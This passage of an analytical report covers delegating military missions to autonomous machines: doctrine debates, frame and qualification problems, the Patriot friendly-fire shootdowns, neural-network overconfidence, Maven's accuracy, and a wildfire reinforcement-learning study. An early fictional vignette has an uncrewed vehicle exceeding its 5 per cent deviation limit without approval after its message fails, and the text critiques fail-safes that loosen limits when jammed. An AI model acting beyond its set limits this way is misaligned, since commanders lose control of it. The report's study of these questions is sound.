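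One reply illustrates delegation to machines with an invented mission. An unconscious soldier needs surgery, but nearby air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander gives a spoken order to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. One is fast and exposed, one runs off-road under partial cover, and one is well hidden but slow and steep. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

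On the way, dry ground throws up more dust than expected. The vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then it reaches a fallen tree. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, on the grounds that the intent was to save a life, stay in cover and avoid delay. The commander receives the news and approves while the vehicle is partway round.

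This story supports the newer ratings in the table. Hepworth and colleagues left competence out of their comparison.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | The machine cannot trust a person, though a commander can gain confidence in the machine |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | The machine can hold a working model of the mission |
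| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent gives the machine goals and limits to plan within |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders state the result and the constraints but not the method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | The vehicle worked out a detour that nobody had programmed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines can put numbers on risks |

The vehicle is fictional, as its creators say, so its success cannot show that a real one would succeed. The story does show that the language of mission command can describe a machine's behaviour fairly naturally, but the vehicle takes little initiative. On a one-hour journey, going from the 5 per cent limit to 7 per cent adds only 72 seconds. Blocked tracks are routine for a vehicle that plans routes, and the purpose of the order is never in doubt. A harder test would have the enemy overrun the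 field hospital while the vehicle was out of contact.

The story's built-in safeguards include the reporting limits, a second message when the first one fails, and what Hepworth and colleagues call a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy". A fail-safe normally restricts a machine that loses its link, but this one gives it more freedom to act. The US Army likewise asks people who cannot reach their commander to act more independently. In a machine, this creates a weakness, because an enemy with a jammer can loosen its limits at will. With an ambulance, the result may be a delay of a few minutes, but few commanders would want an armed drone to become freer whenever the enemy chose.

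### Deciding in advance

Devitt's version of human command gives the machine less freedom. It is based on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments to give or withhold once they can no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", the people responsible for a weapon would authorize and limit its actions before deployment, when they have time to deliberate and consult experts.

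Commanders would prepare by working with the system in training, trials and simulation. The simulation would run slowly for a system that acts faster than people can think, such as a cyber defence, so that they could examine each decision, and fast for an undersea patrol where little happens for weeks. Devitt treats the resulting document as a contract that investigators could consult if something went wrong.

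This arrangement makes it much clearer who is responsible. It helps less with unexpected situations, because a directive covers only what its signatories imagined, much like a rule-based program written in ordinary language. Devitt accepts that a contract may not explain unexpected emergent behaviour, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for the law. The method suits a commander who is willing to confine the machine to the directive, but this kind of delegation leaves out much of what makes mission command useful.

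### The replacement soldier

Corn starts from the claim that soldiers are autonomous weapon systems. They reason for themselves, no training covers everything they will meet, and some commit crimes. The law lets them fight anyway, because they belong to an organisation that shapes and disciplines their judgment. Corn concludes that the law cannot demand zero risk from a machine either, and that a machine that met the required standard should be free to use force on the same terms as a soldier.

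Corn does not, however, think that commanders can treat a machine like any other trained subordinate. A unit's leaders continue to shape their soldiers for as long as they serve together, but they cannot do this with a truly autonomous weapon. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement who goes straight from basic training into combat. Even that comparison is too favourable to the machine, because a new soldier starts absorbing the unit's habits on arrival.

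Corn places the most important controls before the weapon enters service, and asks for a higher standard than soldiers have to meet. The buyers must define the weapon's task and purpose precisely. The state must set standards of legal compliance and refuse to field any weapon that falls short. Lawyers who understand the technology must review the weapon. Corn would also extend criminal responsibility to the officials who approve it, because the commander in the field has so little influence over it.

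Defining the task matters because the same lack of judgment can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. The Phalanx gun, which defends American warships against missiles, cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. It rarely needs to, because little except an attacking missile flies fast and low towards a warship at sea. A landmine is equally indiscriminate, but civilians walk in the places where landmines are laid. Armies already apply similar thinking to people. Corn notes that planners try not to send a unit trained for high-intensity combat on a peacekeeping mission, which in this report's terms would take the unit outside its training conditions.

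Corn is too confident that experts can find the flaws in artificial intelligence. He justifies the higher standard partly by saying that they can "debug" it to a degree of certainty that is impossible with people, whose flaws may stay hidden until they do something terrible. That is plausible for written rules, but a learned model's behaviour depends on a vast set of fitted numbers, where flaws can also stay hidden. Corn admits that validating such weapons is a complex question and sets it aside, but he insists that nobody should field a weapon that can't be validated. He and the critics agree on that point, and much of their quarrel is about what testing can establish.

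### What would count against each reply

| Position and holders | Step of the objection it denies | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect trouble and switch to a fallback (the US directive as Corn summarizes it) | Machines often fail silently | Monitors miss many of the scenes that drones misjudge, or combat seldom offers a safe fallback |
| Compare machines with real soldiers (Heller, Lewis, Arkin) | People usually notice when orders no longer fit | Tired, frightened people with the same information catch obsolete orders clearly more often than machines do |
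| Newer models bring background knowledge (Hepworth and colleagues) | Machines are unreliable in situations their makers did not foresee | General-purpose models handle familiar missions well but fail on new ones |
| Delegate by degree and within limits (Bunker, Hepworth and colleagues, Devitt, Corn) | None of the premises, only the conclusion | Machines often break their limits, or commanders cannot tell beforehand which missions will stay within them |

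## Why rule-based autonomy fails in situations its authors did not foresee

Decades ago, AI researchers trying to get computers to reason about everyday actions worked out much of why machines that follow written rules fail in unforeseen situations. A rule can be correct for every case its author considered and still give a disastrous answer in another, and nothing in the rule shows which cases the author considered.

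### What an action leaves alone

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem. They wanted a program to deduce the result of a plan from sentences about what each action does. When they tried to prove that a person could look up a phone number and then make a call, they had to add a premise that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number.

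*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simpler case with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they leave open whether moving it changed its colour. Whoever writes the rules has to add another, called a frame axiom, stating that moving an object does not change its colour.

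The number of frame axioms grows quickly. A program that covers 50 actions and 200 facts has 10,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes four facts, 200 pairs need a sentence about what changes, and the other 9,800 need a frame axiom stating that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Each extra action adds almost 200 more frame axioms.

The logician Raymond Reiter published an elegant solution in 1991. He wrote one sentence for each fact, instead of one for each pair. His successor-state axioms all have the same form:

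A fact holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

Under the axiom for the bridge, the enemy would hold it after an event if they had just captured it, or if they already held it and friendly troops had not just captured it. The program now needs 200 of these axioms, plus 50 sentences defining when each action is possible, so 250 sentences replace 10,000.

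Other researchers used default reasoning, in which a program assumes that a fact stays the same unless it has evidence of a change. In ordinary logic, adding a sentence never removes a conclusion, so they had to invent logics in which new information can cancel an old inference. The early versions failed on a well-known example from 1987, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a turkey. These logics could not rule out that the gun had unloaded itself during the wait, since that story contains no more changes than the one in which the turkey dies. Later versions fixed this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the narrow problem as more or less solved.

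Reiter's method works only if the author has listed every event that could change a fact, and default reasoning treats an absence of news as a reason to believe that nothing has changed. Both assumptions matter when jamming cuts a drone's link. If the drone's program recorded at take-off that the enemy holds a bridge, it will keep deducing that the enemy holds it. The deduction is valid, and on most missions its conclusion will be true, but commanders want disciplined initiative for the missions on which the conclusion is false.

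### A rule for the bridge

McCarthy described the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list everything that might stop a rule from applying. In one of his examples, a person can cross a river in a rowing boat only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, and so on, and more conditions can always be added.

A first rule for the eight drones might be to attack any vehicle on the bridge or its approaches. After a little thought, its author would add exceptions.

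- Do not attack if the vehicle carries a red cross or red crescent.
- Do not attack if the vehicle answers a coded radio query as friendly.
- Do not attack if unarmed people are standing near it.
- Do not attack if headquarters has cancelled the strike.

Now friendly troops capture the bridge and start driving across it. The radio query and the cancellation should both protect them, but the enemy is jamming the radio. The author foresees this and adds that a drone without a link may attack only vehicles heading for the near bank, as an enemy assault would. But the friendly troops are bringing their wounded back to the near bank in captured trucks with no red cross on them, so the drone attacks the trucks.

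The author could write an exception for this case too, perhaps based on whether the troops on the near bank are shooting. But suppose those troops withdrew during the night, and the commander now wants the bridge intact for a counter-attack. The trucks are the enemy's, and no exception applies. The strike would protect nobody and might wreck the bridge, but no one could tell that from observing the trucks.

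A program can follow the rule "do not attack if the attack no longer serves its purpose" only if somebody has also written down how to determine when that is the case. The rule seems to cover every situation, and doctrine requires roughly the same of human subordinates, but writing those instructions for a program again requires the author to foresee the situations it will face.

Default reasoning helps a program act without first disproving every possible exception, but it doesn't supply the exceptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, moving an object doesn't change its colour unless someone moves it into a pot of paint. Until a person adds that exception, even a program with the right logic will infer that a red object dropped into blue paint is still red.

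### Deciding which facts matter

Even if an author could write down enough facts, the program would still have to find the few relevant ones in time to use them.

In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett explained this with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had that fact in its memory but did not work out that the bomb would come along. Its designers therefore build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still adding to its list of thousands of things to ignore when its bomb goes off.

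Engineers usually have the program update only the facts that an action directly concerns. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates the position of the cup, but if a spoon was in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon is now wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that what counts as relevant depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, while a robot that is cleaning needs to know that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. An author can write rules about which facts matter in which context, but the program then needs rules for recognizing the context, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this regress has no end.

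In the bridge example, a drone's sensors might well register that the near bank is quiet, along with the wind, the height of the river, the spacing of the trucks and thousands of other things. Nothing in the readings indicates that the quiet, out of all of these, is evidence of who owns the trucks. A rule could make that link, but only if a programmer had foreseen the situation.

People overlook relevant facts too, so the standard for a machine is lower, but engineers still need a way to meet it. Dreyfus and the others argued only against machines that store their knowledge as explicit sentences. Whether language models have acquired common sense in another way is a separate question for experiments to settle. Even for rule-based machines, the difficulty disappears in a small enough world, such as chess, where the rules fix in advance everything that could be relevant.

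### Expert systems and CYC

Engineers ran into the same trouble in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. Stanford researchers built one called MYCIN to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, and outside specialists rated its advice about as highly as that of Stanford's own doctors. McCarthy pointed out that for a case of cholera, MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration first, because none of the program's rules dealt with keeping the patient alive during treatment. Douglas Lenat, another American AI researcher, liked to describe a program for skin diseases that would diagnose a rusty car with measles.

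Researchers came to call this weakness brittleness. Lenat thought that expert systems broke down at the edge of their subject because they had no ordinary knowledge to fall back on. In 1984 he started a project in Texas called CYC to supply that knowledge, and in the mid-1980s he and two colleagues published an article about it with "brittleness" in the title. His team set out to write the knowledge down by hand, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia to print, such as that people who die stay dead. He hoped that after about ten years CYC would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

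The team ran into versions of the problems above and worked around some of them. They divided the knowledge into contexts, so that vampires could exist in fiction but not in biology. Because general deduction was far too slow, they also wrote about a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules. By Lenat's death in 2023, CYC held tens of millions of statements, and his company had sold applications built on it to customers including a large hospital.

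CYC never became the self-educating program that Douglas Lenat had promised. It is the longest serious attempt to write down common sense, so its record is evidence against the idea that adding enough rules would eliminate brittleness. That evidence is weakened because the company developing CYC published little and outsiders rarely got to test the system.

### What thousands of rules can do

Rules have also produced very capable machines. In the 1990s the University of Michigan and its partners built TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft so that trainees and commanders had realistic aircraft to work with. Its designers interviewed pilots and turned what they learned into more than 5,000 rules. One rule might require a pilot who has fired a missile guided by the aircraft's radar to keep that radar on the target. Others covered formation flying, talking to controllers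 and breaking off when fuel ran low.

In 1997 TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in a training exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours. It could carry out most of the missions that such aircraft fly, coordinate with people and other simulated pilots, and accept new orders in the air. Accepting new orders in the air looks a lot like mission command.

But the pilots were flying in a simulator. Programmers had created every object in it, and the simulator described those objects to the pilots in symbols, whereas a real pilot has to interpret a blurred shape or an ambiguous radar return. New orders also came in a form the rules covered. The 5,000 rules were enough within those limits, but the exercise could not show what would happen outside them.

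### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot is a rule-based weapon that was used in conditions that did not suit its rules. It fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Its computers classify each object on the radar, and the crew see the classifications as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains.

Hawley worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that a contractor's engineer told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the skies are much more cluttered. Early studies by Hawley and others supported the view that Patriot's rules were too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic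 mode. That caution faded after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found that the software had classified the aircraft by its flight profile and its failure to answer an electronic "friend or foe" query. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

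The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. Together, the two inquiries show how many assumptions were wrong.

| What the rules and procedures relied on | What was the case in March 2003 |
|---|---|
| Only a missile flies like this without answering the query | A landing jet with a broken transponder did both |
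| A crew whose transponder fails will know it and follow a special procedure | The Tornado's crew probably had no warning |
| The battery can also use a second, simpler identification code | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Headquarters can supply the wider picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Enemy missiles will arrive in large numbers | Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles |

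The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it and got no answer. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired at what was actually a Tornado jet, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

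The software and the crew both applied their criteria correctly. The failure was also silent, because the screen showed a missile with no indication that the evidence was thin. The battery had only a relayed radio link to its headquarters, which put it in a similar position to a jammed drone. The British inquiry thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

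The second shootdown came on 2 April. To prevent another, commanders had put Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. By Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database differs slightly, reporting Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile.

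Theodore Postol, a physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, said at the time that Iraq's air force was grounded, so there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. In effect, the batteries already had an exception for aircraft, since Patriot's job in the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board, was to stop ballistic missiles and defend itself, not to shoot at aircraft. The exception did not save the Tornado because the software had not classified it as an aircraft. An exception can fail together with the rule it is supposed to correct when both depend on the same classification.

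Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy targets that even a low error rate per sortie meant a large share of engagements hit friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but the American Patriots had only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. At the same error rate per sortie, a war with 900 enemy missiles and 410 friendly sorties would produce about 0.02 wrongful shootdowns. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack of that kind.

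Patriot did well against the missiles it was there to stop. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success.

The shootdowns support the objection, though not quite as critics state it, because much of what the rules' authors did not foresee was already on record in the same army. Nobody seems to have foreseen the exact combination of failures that killed the Tornado's crew, but many people knew about the individual failures. Hawley writes that tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the information never reached the crews' training. The identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises.

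### Rules that people can read

Defenders of written rules can point out that investigators could read Patriot's criteria and say what was wrong with them. An engineer can correct a rule that is too broad and know exactly which words have changed.

This is an advantage over learned models, though reading each rule is much easier than predicting how thousands of them will combine. The order to bring launchers to "ready" and the standby measure were each harmless on their own. The Army also found it hard to fix the problem by revising the software. In a later test of new software written partly in response to the shootdowns, Hawley and his colleagues still saw mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, far too often.

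An author can also make refusal the default. The drone would attack only if it could confirm every item on a list, and would hold fire in any unlisted circumstance. The author then doesn't have to imagine every reason not to attack.

The more conditions a drone must confirm before it attacks, the more genuine targets it will refuse to attack. Suppose it must confirm ten conditions and, for a genuine target, can confirm each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will attack only about 60 per cent of genuine targets (0.95¹⁰). An enemy who knows the conditions can bring that figure close to zero by making just one of them impossible to confirm, for instance by putting an unfamiliar cover over every truck.

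Whether a weapon can safely hold fire depends on what it is protecting. After the second shootdown, the Air Force accepted the risk of holding fire when it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to obtain permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

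A drone that refuses by default would still attack the friendly troops in their captured trucks if every condition on the list were met. The author could require a recent report that the enemy still holds the bridge, but a jammed drone can't receive one, so it would never attack.

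## Why learned systems fail with high confidence

Patriot's screen gave its crew no measure of confidence, but a learned recogniser normally gives a confidence score with its answer, such as "truck, 98 per cent". That score often stays high even when a picture is unlike the training data, partly because of how the software calculates it and partly because of what the network learned in training. If the score dropped whenever a picture was unfamiliar, a drone could hold fire below some threshold, and few of its recognition errors would go unflagged.

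### From a picture to a percentage

The drone's computer receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, and repeats the process through many layers. Between layers, a simple function changes some of the numbers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score for each class of object that the makers chose. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class usually gets the highest score on a set of labelled pictures.

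Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so most classifiers convert them into confidences with the softmax formula:

confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all classes

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Raising it to any power gives a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the confidences add up to one. Suppose the classifier on one of the bridge drones has three classes and gives a picture scores of 8, 4 and 3.

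| Class | Score | e^score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 8 | 2,981 | 97.6% |
| Tank | 4 | 54.6 | 1.8% |
| Ambulance | 3 | 20.1 | 0.7% |

Now a hay wagon comes onto the bridge. It doesn't look much like any of the three, and it scores −2 for truck, −6 for tank and −7 for ambulance. The confidences are the same as before, with 97.6 per cent for truck. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, which are still 4 and 5, so it ignores how low the scores are, which was the only sign that nothing fitted well. Equal scores would give 33 per cent each, which is as close as this classifier can get to indicating that the object is none of the three.

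If everything on the bridge is a truck, a tank or an ambulance, it makes sense to ask only which of them is most likely, and softmax is the standard way to turn scores into that estimate. The 97.6 per cent is conditional on the object being one of those three, and the wagon is not.

Engineers can drop the assumption by adding an "other" class or by giving each class its own yes-or-no score, but neither fully solves the problem. Engineers have to collect examples for the "other" class, and the model will put the wagon there only if it resembles those examples more than it resembles a truck. A separate "truck" score can also be high for something that isn't a truck.

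### Certainty that grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks become more confident, rather than less, as inputs move further from the training data.

The proof relies on the shape of a ReLU's graph, which is two straight lines joined at a bend. A network built from ReLUs therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by a larger and larger number moves the input along a straight line. Such a line can't re-enter a region it has left, so the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on each score changes at its own steady rate, so the gap between the leading class and the others keeps growing.

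Softmax quickly turns growing gaps into near-certainty. Gaps of 4 and 5 gave 97.6 per cent confidence. Doubling them to 8 and 10 gives 99.96 per cent, and doubling them again gives 99.99999 per cent. The result holds for almost every starting picture, provided that no two classes have identical rates in the final region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

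Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a camera cannot produce arbitrarily bright pictures. They therefore measured the confidence of a network they had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A network that gave all ten kinds equal probability would have a confidence of 10 per cent. Theirs averaged 95 per cent on new photographs of those ten kinds, 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers and 82.5 per cent on smoothed random noise.

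This overconfidence is a property of a particular design, not of machine learning in general. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older type of network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, spreads its confidence almost evenly across the possible classes when the input is far from all of those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network that provably outscores the other classes far from the training data.

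That repair helps less at the bridge than it might seem. An image of a truck under an unfamiliar cover is still mathematically close to the training images, since its pixels have ordinary values and most of the picture is road, river and sky. A network might still get it wrong with high confidence because of the features it learned to rely on.

### Shortcuts and shifts

Suppose that 95 per cent of the training pictures with a truck show a dirt track, and 95 per cent of those without a truck show grass. A network that relied only on the ground, and reported a truck whenever the picture showed dirt, would be right 95 per cent of the time, both on these pictures and on test pictures from the same collection. If an army used it where half of all scenes showed dirt, whether or not a truck was present, it would be right 50 per cent of the time, but its confidence would not drop, because the dirt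 would be just as easy to detect.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network relies on a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't the one its makers intended. Training rewards only correct answers, so when two features predict the label equally well, nothing in the process favours the one a person would choose. Real networks can rely partly on background, camera angle or season without their makers knowing, though they seldom depend on anything as crude as the colour of the ground.

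Distribution shift is any difference between the mix of situations in the training data and the mix in use. It can cause errors even when a network hasn't learned a shortcut, for instance when snow hides the outline that the network rightly uses. Shortcuts make a network vulnerable to many more shifts, including some that a human observer would barely notice.

### Missiles from above and tanks in snow

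A striking military example comes from an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

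If the system's confidence of about 90 per cent had been accurate, about 10 in every 100 answers would have been wrong, but about 75 were. An order to hold fire below 80 per cent confidence would have prevented few of those mistakes if most of the individual confidence figures were close to 90. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which change caused the errors. His figures are also round and come from a single experimental program.

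Cummings, who analyzed self-driving crashes, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness arises when too much of the training data comes from one viewpoint or sensor. Car companies can send vehicles out to film more pedestrians, but armed forces have few chances to photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. They have plenty of overhead imagery but little of other types.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into a system that helps people choose targets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert failed in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. They failed again in Ukraine, where they could not recognize objects in snow or distinguish working tanks from tanks whose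 turrets had been blown off.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, gives figures for the early deployments. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives a baseline for Afghanistan, and the Kyiv Independent (2024) repeats Bloomberg's figures for tanks.

| Maven's setting | Reported result | Account |
|---|---|---|
| First deployments, from 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
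| Afghanistan | About 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, as reported in April 2024 | About 60% identified, falling to 30% in snow | The Kyiv Independent |

The rows do not form a single trend, because a false detection is a different error from a missed tank. The fall from 70 to 30 per cent between Afghanistan and the Philippines and the halving in snow are the most informative comparisons, because each shows how performance on one kind of task changes in new surroundings.

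Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time in the Bloomberg comparison. This favours people, but the Kyiv Independent gives no figure for soldiers looking at snowy pictures, and they presumably do worse in snow too. Kraus reports that during one American raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

The Maven figures are evidence of brittleness but not of silent failure, because they don't include how confident the algorithms were. Of these military cases, only the Air Force test includes a figure for confidence.

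### A coordinator trained on easy fires

Under mission command, a drone would have to choose and change its actions as well as recognize objects, and learned decision-making can also fail in a similar way outside its training conditions.

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design*, studied this with simulated wildfires. Their software coordinator directs five seaplanes and five smaller electric aircraft that take off vertically. Every ten simulated minutes, it receives data on the fire, the weather and the aircraft's positions, and assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas or building a line to contain the fire. Each aircraft then picks its own targets within its assigned tactic. A run ends when the fleet contains the fire, when the fire escapes a map ten kilometres square, or after 24 hours.

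Çetinkaya and colleagues trained three versions of the coordinator by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. The reward came from a score that is close to 1 when the damage is slight and usually negative when the fire escapes. One version trained on a simulated Palisades, the Californian town that burned in January 2025, another on a harder, invented fire in the Pyrenees, and the third on both at once. Each trained on 150,000 simulated fires in total.

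They then tested every coordinator on 1,000 new fires in each place, and on 1,000 more on Salamis, a Greek island where none of the coordinators had trained. For comparison, they ran random tactics and a simple fixed rule that sent the seaplanes to protect towns and the electric craft to protect water sources.

| Average score | Palisades (easy) | Salamis (medium) | Pyrenees (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
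| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | 0.381 | −0.113 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.785 | 0.017 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.824 | 0.018 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | 0.588 | −0.088 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | 0.420 | −0.122 |

The Palisades coordinator contained 98.1 per cent of fires in the area where it trained, against 87.9 per cent for random tactics. In the Pyrenees it contained 6.2 per cent, barely more than the 5.5 per cent for random tactics and slightly less than the fixed rule. Even the coordinator trained in the Pyrenees contained only 15.5 per cent, so the fleet was too small for most fires there under any coordinator. On Salamis the Palisades coordinator's average was below that of random tactics, despite its training on 150,000 fires.

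Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy. Nearly any tactics work there, so training did little to favor good ones. Skill transferred well in the other direction, from the hard scenario to the easier ones.

In a side experiment that looks much like shortcut learning, another Pyrenees coordinator was trained on fires that always started at the same spot. It averaged 0.927 on those fires and −0.069 when the starting point varied within an area of four square kilometres. Someone who had seen only its training scores would have thought it by far the best of the Pyrenees coordinators.

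The coordinators could output only a choice of tactics, so they could not signal that a fire was unfamiliar. Their input included a tag that identified the scenario, but training in one place did not teach a coordinator what a different tag might mean.

The study used a civilian simulation with perfect information, aircraft that always obey, and no enemy. All three make the task easier than a battle, so harsh testing probably did not cause the drop in performance. The study is closer to mission command than the recognition cases are, because the coordinator pursued a stated purpose and chose its own means. But the purpose never changed and only the task became harder, so the study doesn't show how the machine would handle an order that had become pointless.

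### What broader training can repair

The same experiment contains the best reply to the objection. A coordinator trained on both fires closed the whole gap, matching each specialist in that specialist's own territory. It also had the highest average on the island that none of them had seen. Its training was more varied than the specialists' training, but the amount was the same.

However, a coordinator that trained on 75,000 Palisades fires and then 75,000 Pyrenean ones did worse in both places than one that trained on the two together, perhaps because it partly forgot the earlier lessons. Training on both also did not fully protect the combined coordinator from harsher weather. When Çetinkaya and colleagues made the Palisades weather five degrees hotter, drier, and windier by a fifth, its score fell from 0.973 to 0.380. It still did better than random tactics, whose score fell to 0.116.

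Maven also recovered with better data. The Americans gathered more images, including satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain their algorithms. Manson says detection scores then began to rise again. Kraus reports that by May 2022 an American headquarters was frequently using Maven to help pass possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 passed on its busiest day. Since 2023 the Pentagon has collected a huge number of pictures of Chinese ships, and it recently demonstrated an algorithm that can recognize a Chinese destroyer. But according to Manson, accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and on a boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking.

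Where real pictures are scarce, engineers can use augmentation, which means adding copies of existing pictures that have been altered, such as by cropping, mirroring, darkening or adding artificial snow. They can also generate synthetic pictures of rare targets. These methods help with the variations that engineers think to include. The CIFAR-10 network that labelled pictures of house numbers with 80 per cent confidence had already trained on cropped and mirrored copies, but that did not prepare it for pictures of other things.

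Hein and colleagues tried to train the network directly to be cautious. They added noise images to the training data, including noise adjusted to produce the highest possible confidence, and penalized confident predictions on these images. The average confidences changed as follows.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten known kinds | 94.9% | 94.8% |
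| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of a hundred other kinds of thing | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |

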